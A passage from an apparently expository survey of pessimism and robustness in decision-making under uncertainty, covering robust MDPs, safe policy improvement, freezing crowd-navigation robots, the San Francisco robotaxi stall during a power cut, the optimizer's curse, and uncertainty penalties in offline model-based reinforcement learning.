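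Sometimes the uncertainty is separate for each state, for instance when the designer has estimated each state's transition probabilities from different records. The rectangular set then contains only possible models. Its worst member may still be extremely improbable, because every estimate would have to be wrong in the harmful direction at once. If each of 20 independent estimates has a 10% chance of being that wrong, the chance that all of them are is $10^{-20}$.

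### The price of a better worst case

Even when a planner computes the worst case correctly, improving it sacrifices some return under the nominal model, which is the designer's best single estimate. To measure this tradeoff, Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, maximised a weighted sum of a policy's return under the nominal model and its return under the worst model. When only the rewards are uncertain, their method finds the best policies for all possible weights in one run, so a designer can see the whole range of compromises before choosing one.

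Planning for the worst plausible model has been applied to a machine that becomes more expensive to run as it wears out. At each stage, the operator can replace it at a known price or keep running it at an uncertain cost. The best policy for the nominal model had an expected cost of 16.79 under that model and a worst-case cost of 29.28. The most cautious policy raised the expected cost by about 12%, to 18.76, and lowered the worst-case cost by about 12%, to 25.68.

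Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely the bad case is and how much harm it would do. Intermediate policies may be more attractive than either extreme. The frontier in this kind of problem is curved (or made of straight segments that approximate a curve), so the first increases in nominal cost give at least as much protection per unit as later ones. Xu and Mannor also simulated each policy 300 times with running costs drawn at random from their allowed ranges. Policies close to the nominal optimum had the lowest average cost but did worse on measures that heavily penalised very high costs.

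When the transitions are uncertain, the best compromise is harder to calculate because it can depend on how the agent reached its current state, not just on the state itself. In Xu and Mannor's example, an agent in a certain state can take a safe action worth 5 under both models, or a risky one worth 8 under the nominal model and 4 under the worst. One route leads to this state under both models. If the models have equal weight, an agent that arrives this way should take the risky action, which scores 8 + 4 = 12, over the safe one, which scores 5 + 5 = 10. Another route leads to the state only under the worst model. An agent that arrives this way should take the safe action, because 5 is better than 4 and its choice no longer affects the nominal score.

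### Smaller uncertainty sets

The cost of caution also depends on the size of the uncertainty set. Designers commonly use a confidence region, which is large enough to contain the true model with a chosen probability, $1-\delta$. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, give a standard formula for one. If the data contain $N$ observations of an action in a state, the region allows the probabilities to differ from the observed frequencies by a total of

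$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{N} \ln \frac{|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With 50 states, two actions, 95% confidence and 100 observations of each action in each state, this comes to 0.92. The planner may then move up to 46% of the probability from the best outcomes to the worst. Reducing that to 5% would take about 8,500 observations of every action in every state. Hardly any real dataset is so thorough, and a planner that has to assume such large errors will reject many good policies.

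Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, argue that this is more cautious than the guarantee requires. The guarantee is that the true return will be at least as high as the planner's worst-case figure. For this to hold with 95% confidence, the worst value in the set must be no higher than the true value 95% of the time, and a set can meet this condition without containing the true model. Petrik and Russell therefore use the posterior to choose each set's position and size. Their sets offer the same level of safety as confidence regions and lead to better policies. However, this improvement depends on the prior. The formula above holds whichever model is true, provided the observations are independent samples, while a Bayesian guarantee can fail if the prior gives too little probability to models like the true one.

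Lobo and colleagues compared both kinds of robust set with their own soft-robust method, which mixes average returns with returns under the worst models. In a simulated pest-control problem, a farmer chooses among five levels of pesticide after seeing only 300 recorded transitions. Planning with the average model produced the highest mean profit but left a significant chance of losing more than \$5,000. A robust policy based on confidence regions reduced that risk but lowered the mean profit, and it did little to limit the rare but very large losses. The soft-robust policies offered better combinations of average and worst-case profit than policies based on either kind of robust set.

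In an inventory problem with 50 recorded transitions, the confidence regions did very poorly. The sets fitted to the posterior matched the soft-robust method's average profit, though not its best results under bad models. These comparisons come from small simulations, as does a third, in which Lobo and colleagues used a cancer simulator. Giving more weight to the worst models improved results under bad models when they tested the policies on the same sampled models they had used for planning, but this pattern did not fully hold on fresh samples from the same posterior. A designer who judges the trade-off between average results and results under bad models using only the planning models may therefore overestimate how much protection extra caution will provide.

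### Comparison with the current policy

Many organisations already use a policy and want to know whether a new one would be at least as good. The usual test compares the new policy's worst-case return with the current policy's best-case return. Petrik and colleagues show that this can reject a policy that is certain to be an improvement. In their example, the new policy earns 1 more than the current one in a well-understood state. Both policies then face the same uncertain event, which brings either 10 or −10, so the new policy earns 11 or −9 and the current one earns 10 or −10. The test rejects the new policy because −9 is less than 10, even though the new policy earns 1 more whichever outcome occurs. It would also reject a policy identical to the current one, because −10 is less than 10.

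Their alternative compares the new policy $\pi$ with the baseline $\pi_B$ under the same model each time:

$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \left[ V_P^{\pi}(s_1) - V_P^{\pi_B}(s_1) \right].$$

In the example, the difference is 1 in both cases, so the planner adopts the new policy. The chosen policy's worst-case difference is never negative, because the planner can always keep the baseline. If the true model is in the set, the chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline. The agent can also follow the baseline in states where the model is poor and change only the decisions whose outcomes it can predict well.

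This fairer comparison is NP-hard even when the uncertainty set is rectangular, because it requires finding a single model that is bad for one policy and good for the other. Petrik and colleagues approximate it by assuming the model is accurate for the baseline's actions, which reduces the problem to an ordinary robust MDP. This is reasonable when the data come from the baseline, as business and hospital records often do. But the assumption also removes some possible models from the set, so the guarantee no longer strictly holds if the baseline's actions are poorly understood.

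In a test on a model of customers using a website, the approximation improved on the baseline much more than the usual robust test did when there was little data, while simply trusting the fitted model could produce a policy significantly worse than the baseline. The approximation also gave the best results in most cases in a task of buying and selling energy with a battery. The battery's physics was well known and only the prices were uncertain, which suits a method that can be bold in some states and cautious in others.

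### Equally robust policies

A robust planner can choose a needlessly poor policy even when its worst case is correct, because it does not distinguish between policies that tie in the worst case. Abate and colleagues describe a state with two actions, one that leads to a reward with probability $\xi$ and another that does so with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ is unknown but lies between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case, $\xi$ is 0 and both actions are useless, so a robust planner may pick either, even though the second is better for every other value of $\xi$.

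Their remedy is to require the policy to be best-effort as well as robust. A policy is best-effort if no other policy dominates it across the models in the set. They prove that some policy always meets both requirements when the set is s-rectangular. The simplest way to look for one is to rerun the planner on the tied policies, using the most favourable model instead of the worst. If a single policy has the highest value, it is best-effort, and a further calculation settles any remaining ties.

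They tried this on a grid where an agent can slip and stay in place. In each direction, the agent could choose an action with a fixed chance of slipping or one whose chance was no higher and possibly lower. PRISM, a popular program for analysing MDPs, chose the better action in between 21% and 90% of the states, depending largely on which action came first in the input file. With the second run, it chose the better action in every state in every test, and the total computing time less than doubled. The second run would improve any robust planner for modest extra computation, but it only decides between policies whose worst cases are equal. It would not help the traveller in the wind, whose planner calculates a worst case of 20 on one route and 12 on the other. Abate and colleagues leave near-ties to future work.

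### The freezing robot

Excessive caution can also stop an agent from acting. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes this "freezing robot problem" in robots that move through crowds. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes needless evasive movements. A person in the same place can usually get through, so a workable path typically exists.

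*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) counts growing uncertainty as one cause of freezing: the further ahead the robot looks, the more places each pedestrian might be, until the possible positions cover the whole floor. The paper also reports an argument that even perfect predictions of each pedestrian would not be enough to prevent freezing. For example, three people might walk side by side toward the robot in a narrow corridor. A perfect forecast of where they would go if the robot were absent shows no gap, but they would see the robot and one of them would step aside. A planner that treats their paths as fixed cannot find this gap, because it appears only in response to the robot's own movement.

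Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, built a planner that takes this response into account. It starts with a separate prediction $p(f_i)$ for the path $f_i$ of each person and of the robot, and multiplies them by a term $\psi$ that depends on all the paths together:

$$p(f_{\text{robot}}, f_1, \dots, f_n) \propto \psi(f_{\text{robot}}, f_1, \dots, f_n)\; p(f_{\text{robot}}) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(f_i).$$

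The term $\psi$ is small if any two paths come too close at the same moment, so in the most probable combination everybody, including the robot, gives way a little. The robot takes the first step of its path in that combination, observes what people do, and recalculates.

They tested several planners in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, in 488 runs over about three months. The robot had to cross six metres of floor, and wore a sun hat so that people would notice it. A run counted as unsafe if an operator stopped the robot because it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress toward avoiding a collision. A planner that predicted each person's movement separately was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs, and the cooperative planner was unsafe in 19% of 108.

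The experiment also separated the effect of cooperation from that of prediction. The noncooperative planner had a detailed model of where diners were likely to go, such as the pizza counter or the soda fountain. A simpler cooperative planner without this model was unsafe in only 28% of 89 runs. Better forecasts of individuals helped, but they could not replace a model of how people and the robot respond to each other.

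These overall figures make the cooperative planners look somewhat safer than they were, because more of their runs took place in sparse crowds. A rough correction, based on the results at each level of crowding, estimates how they would have done with the same mix of crowds as the noncooperative planner. About 32% of runs would have been unsafe with the model of diners' goals and about 42% without it. Both are still well below the noncooperative planner's 63%, although some of the rates for dense crowds are based on fewer than ten runs. Above 0.8 people per square metre, where diners stood almost shoulder to shoulder, all of these planners consistently failed.

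The noncooperative planner's failures show that caution can create danger. It could rarely find a safe path through the middle of the room, so it tried to creep along the walls, where the robot could not steer precisely enough to avoid collisions. A simpler planner, which moved straight ahead and slowed or stopped whenever a collision seemed likely, was always safe by design. But above 0.55 people per square metre, it stopped moving forward and waited for the crowd to thin out.

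The cooperative planner depends on people making room. That was a fair assumption for diners who could see a slow robot, with warning signs at the doors and an operator a few metres away. It would be less safe for a fast vehicle, or among people who were looking elsewhere. More generally, the noncooperative planner's models did not include the crowd's true behaviour, so reducing its uncertainty about each person could not correct the omission.

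### Driverless cars in a power cut

Stopping is not always the safe choice. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out across the city. Fortune (2025) described videos of Waymo's driverless taxis stopping abruptly in front of dark signals. Some stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo explained what happened in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed replies added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service and directed the cars to pull over. It had introduced the confirmation checks early on "out of an abundance of caution", and they had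 worked during smaller outages.

Waymo does not say that its cars use a robust MDP, so this is evidence about a cautious rule and not about any particular algorithm. The rule depended on the assumption that waiting did little harm, which is roughly true for one car at one broken signal, but hundreds of waiting cars can block a city. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) pointed out that the same thing could happen in an earthquake, flood or fire. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the taxis were blocking one another, and that a system that treats each car as independent may have difficulty clearing such a jam.

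In the two-leg trip, treating each leg separately made the planner too pessimistic, because the two dangers could not occur together. In San Francisco, a single cause affected all the signals, and a check that was harmless for each car became harmful for the fleet. Ignoring the connections between uncertain events can therefore exaggerate a danger or hide it. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively during one.

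## The case for pessimism when no new data can be gathered

Researchers most often recommend pessimism for agents that learn offline. Unlike a robot that freezes in a crowd, such an agent cannot watch what happens next and plan again before deployment.

### The optimizer's curse

The selection effect behind planner overfitting arises whenever an agent picks the option with the highest estimated value. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. In their simplest example, three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the agent expects 0.85 on average but gets 0. The effect is weaker when the true values are further apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to some of their simulation results.

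The disappointment is harmless in that example because the other options are no better. It becomes harmful when the options differ in value and some have few records. Suppose a log contains 1,000 pulls of an arm that succeeds half the time, and four pulls each of 100 other arms that succeed 30% of the time. Each poor arm has about an 8% chance of succeeding at least three times out of four, so about eight of them will show a success rate of 75% or more. An agent that trusts the averages will almost certainly pick one of these lucky arms.

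More data doesn't help if it comes from the wrong arm. Chen and colleagues describe a log in which every record but one comes from an arm with a mean reward of 1, and the remaining record comes from an arm with a mean of 0. The rewards have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. An agent that picks the arm with the higher average loses at least 0.075 in expectation, however long the log is, because the single pull of the bad arm may have been lucky. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this problem "spurious correlation". The errors in the estimates would average out if the agent chose its arm without looking at the data, but it uses the same data to estimate the rewards and to choose.

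Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that moves each estimate toward the agent's prior expectation, and moves it further when there are fewer data. If an arm has succeeded in three of four pulls and the agent initially thought every success rate equally likely, the estimate becomes 0.67. If the prior was instead worth ten earlier pulls with three successes, the estimate becomes 0.43. As Lobo and colleagues proved for policies, averaging over the posterior removes the disappointment if the prior is right. The curse is therefore a reason to adjust estimates, and pessimism is one way to do so without a prior.

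### Subtracting a margin for uncertainty

The lower-confidence-bound rule gives each arm $i$ the score

$$\hat\mu_i - \frac{a}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the arm's average recorded reward, $n_i$ is the number of times it appears in the data, and $a$ sets the degree of caution. The agent picks the arm with the highest score. The square root appears because the typical error of an average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Setting $a$ to zero gives the greedy rule, which trusts the averages, and adding the margin instead of subtracting it gives the optimistic rule, which is a common way to encourage exploration online.

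Suppose arm 1 has averaged 0.50 over 1,000 pulls and arm 2 has averaged 0.75 over four. With $a = 1$, the rules give these results, taking arm 1's true mean to be 0.50:

| Rule | Arm 1's score | Arm 2's score | Choice | Loss if arm 2's true mean is 0.3 | Loss if it is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.47 | 0.25 | Arm 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Greedy | 0.50 | 0.75 | Arm 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Optimistic | 0.53 | 1.25 | Arm 2 | 0.2 | 0 |

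Which arm is better depends on whether arm 2's true mean is 0.7 or 0.3. If each pull either succeeds or fails, three successes in four pulls are more than five times as likely with a mean of 0.7 as with 0.3. An agent that initially considered these two means equally likely should therefore choose arm 2. The pessimistic choice, arm 1, needs further support, such as a reason to think that untested arms are usually worse, or a need to avoid doing worse than arm 1.

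The margin also has to grow with the number of arms. With $a = 1$, an arm that succeeded in all four of its pulls scores 0.50 and beats arm 1. A single poor arm would rarely have a perfect record, but there is a 56% chance that at least one of the 100 poor arms in the earlier example does. Chen and colleagues set $a = \sqrt{2\ln(4A/\delta)}$ for $A$ arms, where $\delta$ is the chance of error the designer will accept. If $\delta$ is 5%, then $a$ is about 3.2 for two arms and 4.2 for 101 arms. With $a$ at about 4.2, an arm with a perfect record over four pulls scores about −1.1, far below arm 1's 0.37.

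This rule is maximin applied to a simple uncertainty set. The data leave a range of plausible means for each arm, and the agent picks the arm whose range has the highest lower end. If every arm has the same number of pulls, the margins are equal and all three rules pick the same arm. Pessimism therefore affects the choice only when some arms have more data than others.

### Covering one good policy

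The rule's guarantee has a short proof. Let $b_i$ be the margin for arm $i$, and suppose that every arm's true mean $\mu_i$ is within $b_i$ of its recorded average. If the rule picks arm $i$, then for any other arm $j$,

$$\mu_i \;\ge\; \hat\mu_i - b_i \;\ge\; \hat\mu_j - b_j \;\ge\; \mu_j - 2b_j.$$

The first and last steps hold because the margins are valid, and the middle step holds because arm $i$ has the highest score. The chosen arm is therefore at most $2b_j$ worse than arm $j$. If $j$ is the best arm, this bound depends only on how well the data cover that arm. The same argument bounds the optimistic rule's loss by twice the margin of the arm it picks, which may have hardly any data. An offline agent cannot shrink that margin by pulling the arm, as an online agent would.

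With a margin of $3.2/\sqrt{n}$, the pessimistic choice in the two-arm example is at most about 0.2 worse than arm 1. Relative to arm 2, the limit is 3.2, which is useless when the means lie between 0 and 1. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, note that the guarantee applies to any option the data cover well. If the data contain few records of the best arm but many of a fairly good one, the agent will still do nearly as well as if it had chosen the fairly good one.

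Jin and colleagues extended this result to problems with many states. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backward from the last step of an episode. It estimates the value of each action in each state, subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ for the uncertainty at step $h$, and picks the action with the highest remaining value. The resulting policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$V^*(s_1) - V^{\pi}(s_1) \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_1(s_1,a_1) + \dots + \Gamma_H(s_H,a_H)\big],$$

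where $H$ is the number of steps in the episode and the average is over the states and actions that the best policy $\pi^*$ would visit. The loss is therefore small if the data cover the best policy's path, however sparse they are elsewhere. Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the remaining loss, which comes from gaps in the data along that path.

Chen and colleagues measure coverage by the largest ratio between how often the best policy would visit a state and action and how often that pair appears in the data. For a bandit, this coefficient $C^*$ is 1 divided by the best arm's share of the data. With $N$ records, the pessimistic rule's loss is, with high probability, at most

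$$4\sqrt{\frac{C^* \ln(4A/\delta)}{N}}.$$

If the best arm makes up 1% of the data instead of 50%, reaching the same bound takes fifty times as many records. The agent doesn't need to know $C^*$ or which arm is best.

Earlier guarantees usually required the data to cover every policy the agent might choose. Jiang and Xie show how demanding this can be. If each sequence of actions leads to a different place, twenty choices between two actions create about a million paths, too many for any dataset of reasonable size to cover well. The data is much more likely to cover one good path, especially if competent people produced it.

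The guarantee has two main premises. First, except with a small chosen probability, the penalty must be at least as large as the estimation error for every state, action and step at once. Second, the records must come from the process the agent will face, with outcomes that depend only on the recorded state and action. Suppose doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked strong but did not record this impression. The drug would seem better than it is, and more records would shrink the penalty without correcting the estimate. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, adds that existing guarantees assume the agent's class of models or value functions contains the true one, and that researchers still understand offline learning poorly when that assumption fails.

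### The worst case does not favour pessimism

Jin and colleagues called pessimism "provably efficient" and, for one class of problems, optimal up to certain factors. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) challenged the idea that such results make pessimism the best choice. They studied bandits in which each arm $i$ is pulled a fixed number of times, $n_i$, and compared all rules that pick the arm with the highest $\hat\mu_i + \alpha/\sqrt{n_i}$. A rule is pessimistic if $\alpha$ is negative, greedy if it is zero and optimistic if it is positive.

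For any $\alpha$ within the usual range of confidence margins, the worst-case expected loss is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{n_{\min}}},$$

where $k$ is the number of arms and $n_{\min}$ is the number of pulls of the least-sampled arm. They also prove that no algorithm of any kind can have a worst case better than a constant times $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$. Pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules therefore all have the best possible worst-case rate, up to a logarithmic factor. The least-sampled arm could be slightly better or slightly worse than its rivals without the data showing which. A pessimistic agent loses when this arm is better, and an optimistic one loses when it is worse.

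When algorithms have the same worst-case performance, researchers often compare them by whether they do nearly as well as possible on every individual problem. Some online bandit algorithms achieve this in the long run, but Xiao and colleagues prove that no offline algorithm can. They consider two problems, one in which arm 1 is better and one in which arm 2 is better. A rule that leans toward arm 1 does extremely well on the first problem and badly on the second, while a rule that leans toward arm 2 does the opposite. Every algorithm's loss on at least one of these problems is many times that of the rule suited to that problem, and this ratio grows without limit as the data increase.

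However, the losses in this construction can be tiny. If the less-sampled arm has 100 pulls, the greedy rule's expected loss is below one millionth on both problems, although a rule with the right bias would have a far smaller one. The theorem rules out an algorithm that is nearly best on every problem in relative terms, but a designer may not care about differences this small.

Other cases involve larger losses. Suppose some arms are good and the rest are bad, and the log contains many pulls of some arms and hardly any of the others. If the well-sampled arms are all good, the pessimistic rule picks one of them, while the optimistic rule picks a rarely sampled arm, which may be bad. The optimistic rule does better if the log covers only the bad arms, because it picks a good arm while the pessimistic rule picks a bad one. A hospital whose records cover only older, inferior treatments is in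 this position, and a more cautious analysis would make it even less likely to adopt a better treatment.

Xiao and colleagues simulated both situations with 100 arms whose mean rewards were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and ran each rule 500 times on each problem. The pessimistic rule did best when 30% of the data came from the best arm, or from the tenth best, and the rest were spread evenly. The optimistic rule did best when the best arm or a group of the best arms had very few pulls. The greedy rule did not do best in any of these tests.

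They then asked how often each situation would arise if the well-sampled arms were chosen at random. With two arms, pessimism and optimism were each better on half of the problems. As the number of arms grew, pessimism quickly became the best rule on nearly all of them. They explain that a pessimistic agent needs only one good arm among the well-sampled ones, whereas an optimistic agent needs good data on all the bad arms. For example, if five of ten arms are well sampled, only one of the 252 possible selections consists of the five worst.

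This is the strongest practical evidence for pessimism in the paper, but it depends on the well-sampled arms being chosen at random, which is rarely true of real logs. People tend to repeat what has worked, which helps a pessimistic agent. But a log may predate the best option, or come from an organisation that never tried it.

### Comparisons that do favour pessimism

Xiao and colleagues also found that pessimism is nearly optimal when the loss on each problem is divided by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value, given knowledge of which arm is best. The pessimistic rule's worst ratio is within a logarithmic factor of a constant, while the ratios for the greedy and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily larger.

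In the two-arm example, the difficulty is roughly $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03, if arm 1 is best, and $1/\sqrt{4}$, or 0.5, if arm 2 is best. A loss of 0.2 from wrongly choosing arm 2 therefore counts about sixteen times as much as the same loss from wrongly choosing arm 1. The criterion gives less weight to missing the best option when the data contain little information about it. This may be a fair way to judge an algorithm, but a patient who misses the better treatment is harmed just as much when the evidence for it was thin. Xiao and colleagues present the result as a description of when pessimism helps, which is when the data contain good information about the best option's value.

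*Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) explains why earlier work by Rashidinejad and colleagues could find pessimism optimal without contradicting Xiao and colleagues. The earlier work took the worst case only over problems where the data cover the best arm to a given degree. Xiao and colleagues fixed the number of pulls of each arm and allowed any arm to be the best, including one with hardly any data. Which result applies therefore depends on whether there is reason to believe that the log contains plenty of good decisions. Even then, pessimism is not always best. If more than half of the records come from the best arm, choosing the most common arm has a chance of error that falls exponentially as the data grow.

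Sentenac and colleagues also measure each rule against the policy that produced the log, much as Petrik and colleagues compared new policies with the current one. For a single decision, the pessimistic rule's largest possible shortfall is smaller than the optimistic rule's unless the data are perfectly balanced across the arms. In the two-arm example, it is about 0.03 for the pessimistic rule and 0.5 for the optimistic one, leaving out constants and logarithms. This argument does not assume that the old policy was good, but if that policy was bad, a small shortfall against it is only a weak guarantee.

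The advantage also fades once the agent can learn from its own decisions. If arm 2's true mean is 0.7, an agent that follows the pessimistic rule for 10,000 rounds never tries it and loses about 2,000 in total reward. If the true mean is 0.3, an agent that tests the arm with 100 pulls loses only 20. Sentenac and colleagues prove that the optimistic rule is better by both standards when there are many more rounds than records. Their algorithm plays the pessimistic arm by default. It keeps a running budget and tries the optimistic arm only when the budget ensures that total reward will stay close to what the pessimistic rule would guarantee. The algorithm does nearly as well as the better of the two rules at every point.

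### More than one kind of pessimism

A cautious designer must still choose whether to guard against low return or high regret, and Jiang and Xie show that the two can lead to different choices. Suppose arm 1's mean payoff is known to be 0.5 and arm 2's could be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. The lower-confidence-bound rule, which is pessimistic about return, picks arm 1 because its guaranteed mean is higher. But either arm could turn out to be 0.2 worse than the other, so both have a worst-case regret of 0.2. Tossing a coin between them reduces this to 0.1. An agent that cares about missed opportunities should therefore randomise, which the lower-confidence-bound rule never does.

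An agent can also be pessimistic over a set of plausible value functions, each giving the best return achievable after every action. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) finds that the usual method, which plans for the world with the lowest optimal value, can choose badly. Suppose action A returns 1 in one plausible world and 0.97 in another, while action B returns 0 in the first and 0.99 in the second. The usual method plans for the second world, where the best return is lower, and chooses B. If the first world is the true one, the agent gets 1 less than it could have. A pessimistic agent that instead compares the worst return of each action chooses A, and gets at most 0.02 less than the best return in either world. The paper's own example has losses of the same size.

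The guarantee for each form of pessimism depends on a valid measure of uncertainty. Jiang and Xie note that penalties for individual states and actions are available for linear models but difficult to obtain for neural networks. A common substitute applies the linear formula to the features in a network's last layer, but the proof for linear models no longer holds there.

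## Uncertainty penalties in learned world models

In 2020, two research groups built offline methods, MOPO and MOReL, that replaced the penalty required by theory with a rough substitute, the uncertainty of an ensemble of learned models. These models, often called world models or dynamics models, predict how the world will respond to each action. Both methods worked well enough that many others copied their approach. Later research found that the penalties had often helped for a reason their designers had not intended.

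### Training on imagined experience

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, set out a procedure with four steps:

1. Train several neural networks on the dataset. For any state and action, each network predicts a normal distribution over the next state and reward.
2. Start from a recorded state and let the current policy choose an action. Draw the next state and reward from one of the networks, picked at random, and repeat for a few steps. The result is a rollout, a short stretch of imagined experience.
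3. Replace each imagined reward $r$ with $r - \lambda u(s,a)$, where $u$ measures uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.
4. Train the policy on a mixture of real and imagined experience, then return to step 2 with the improved policy.

The penalty has a firm justification if $u(s,a)$ is at least as large as the model's error for every state and action. A wrong prediction of the next state affects the return only through the value of that state, which limits the harm one error can do. With rewards between 0 and 1 and errors measured in total variation distance, $\lambda = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is enough to cover it. The penalised return of any policy is then no higher than its true return, and the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest penalised return satisfies

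$$V(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \max_\pi \left[ V(\pi) - 2\lambda\, \epsilon(\pi) \right],$$

where $\epsilon(\pi)$ is the total discounted uncertainty that policy $\pi$ meets in the model. As with pessimistic value iteration, the agent does nearly as well as any policy that stays where the model is accurate, which should include the policy that produced the data.

The working version of MOPO departs from this theory. It sets $u$ to the largest standard deviation that any of the networks predicts, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge has no theoretical guarantee. They chose $\lambda$ by trial, mostly between 0.5 and 5. A predicted standard deviation also doesn't measure disagreement between the networks, since they can all predict the same wide range of outcomes, or each predict a different outcome with a small standard deviation.

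MOPO was tested on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded movements by a simulated one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running figure called the half-cheetah. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. With rollouts of only one or five steps, MOPO beat the unpenalised method it builds on in 11 of 12 datasets. The exception was a hopper dataset that included many expert runs, on which MOPO scored 24 and imitating the recorded actions scored 112.

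A harder test used recordings of the half-cheetah running, but rewarded the new policy for jumping as it ran. The best recorded run scored 1,809 under the new reward, while MOPO averaged 4,017. A version that penalised disagreement between the networks averaged 3,577. Without a penalty, MOPO averaged −981 and varied enormously between runs, although the older unpenalised method averaged 2,971. When the half-cheetah only had to run, all three versions of MOPO scored about 6,400. The penalty therefore mattered most when the policy had to depart from the recorded behaviour.

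MOPO could generalize only a limited distance beyond its data. Trained on recordings of a four-legged "ant" running straight ahead, it learned to run at a 30-degree angle with a slightly higher return than the best recorded run. At 60 degrees, its return was less than half that of the best recorded run, and at 90 degrees its average return was negative.

### Halting where the networks disagree

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a threshold instead of a gradual penalty. It trains four networks and measures the largest distance between any two of their predictions. If this distance exceeds the threshold, the imagined rollout moves to an artificial state called HALT, which has a low reward and no exit. Yu and colleagues pointed out that a gradual penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states, which HALT prevents.

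The guarantee for MOReL depends on how soon the best policy would enter the unknown region. If that happens after $T$ steps and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the resulting loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T}\right].$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, this limit is about 1.3 if the best policy stays within known states and actions for 500 steps, and about 121 if it leaves them after 50, on a scale where values run from −100 to 100. Kidambi and colleagues prove that no offline method can do much better in the worst case. But their proof counts a state and action as known only if the model's accuracy there is guaranteed, and agreement among four networks does not guarantee accuracy. In Young's experiment, eight networks agreed almost perfectly on a question even though their data did not determine the answer.

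In the MOReL experiments, planning with a learned model and no safeguard did about as well as several earlier offline methods. After a few hundred more rounds of training, however, its performance often fell, while MOReL's kept rising or held steady. MOReL's predicted return never greatly exceeded its actual return. Data quality still mattered a great deal. On the ant task, MOReL's return was 3,663 with data from a half-trained policy and 1,001 with the same amount of data from a random one.

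*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that ending a rollout in an uncertain region and counting all later reward as zero is equivalent to adding a HALT state with zero reward. If rewards are never negative, zero is the lowest possible future return, so ending the rollout this way is a form of pessimism. The equivalence fails if the method instead adds an estimate of the value still to come. Most methods with short rollouts use such an estimate, which turned out to be a serious weakness.

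### Failure with a perfect model

The designers of these methods assumed the penalty was needed to guard against errors in the learned model. If so, a better model should produce a better policy, and a perfect one should need no penalty. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the simulator and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalty fell to zero everywhere.

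The table gives their D4RL scores for MOBILE, the strongest existing method in their comparison, and for RAVL, the remedy they proposed. "Medium" data come from a half-trained policy, "mixed" data from a policy's whole training history, and "medium-expert" data partly from an expert.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
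| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
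| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

With the perfect model, MOBILE's average score fell from 97 to 39. The half-cheetah results held up fairly well, but the walker could barely move forward.

Sims and colleagues conclude that every method that penalizes model uncertainty would fail in the same way, because all of them reduce to the same procedure when the penalty is zero. MOReL may be an exception, because its designers trained the policy with a different algorithm, and *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes their claim that MOReL does not need severely shortened rollouts. The result applies most clearly to methods that combine short rollouts with MOPO's kind of value learning.

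### Errors that nothing corrects

Such methods train a second kind of network, which estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each real or imagined step, they move this estimate toward a target:

$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s')).$$

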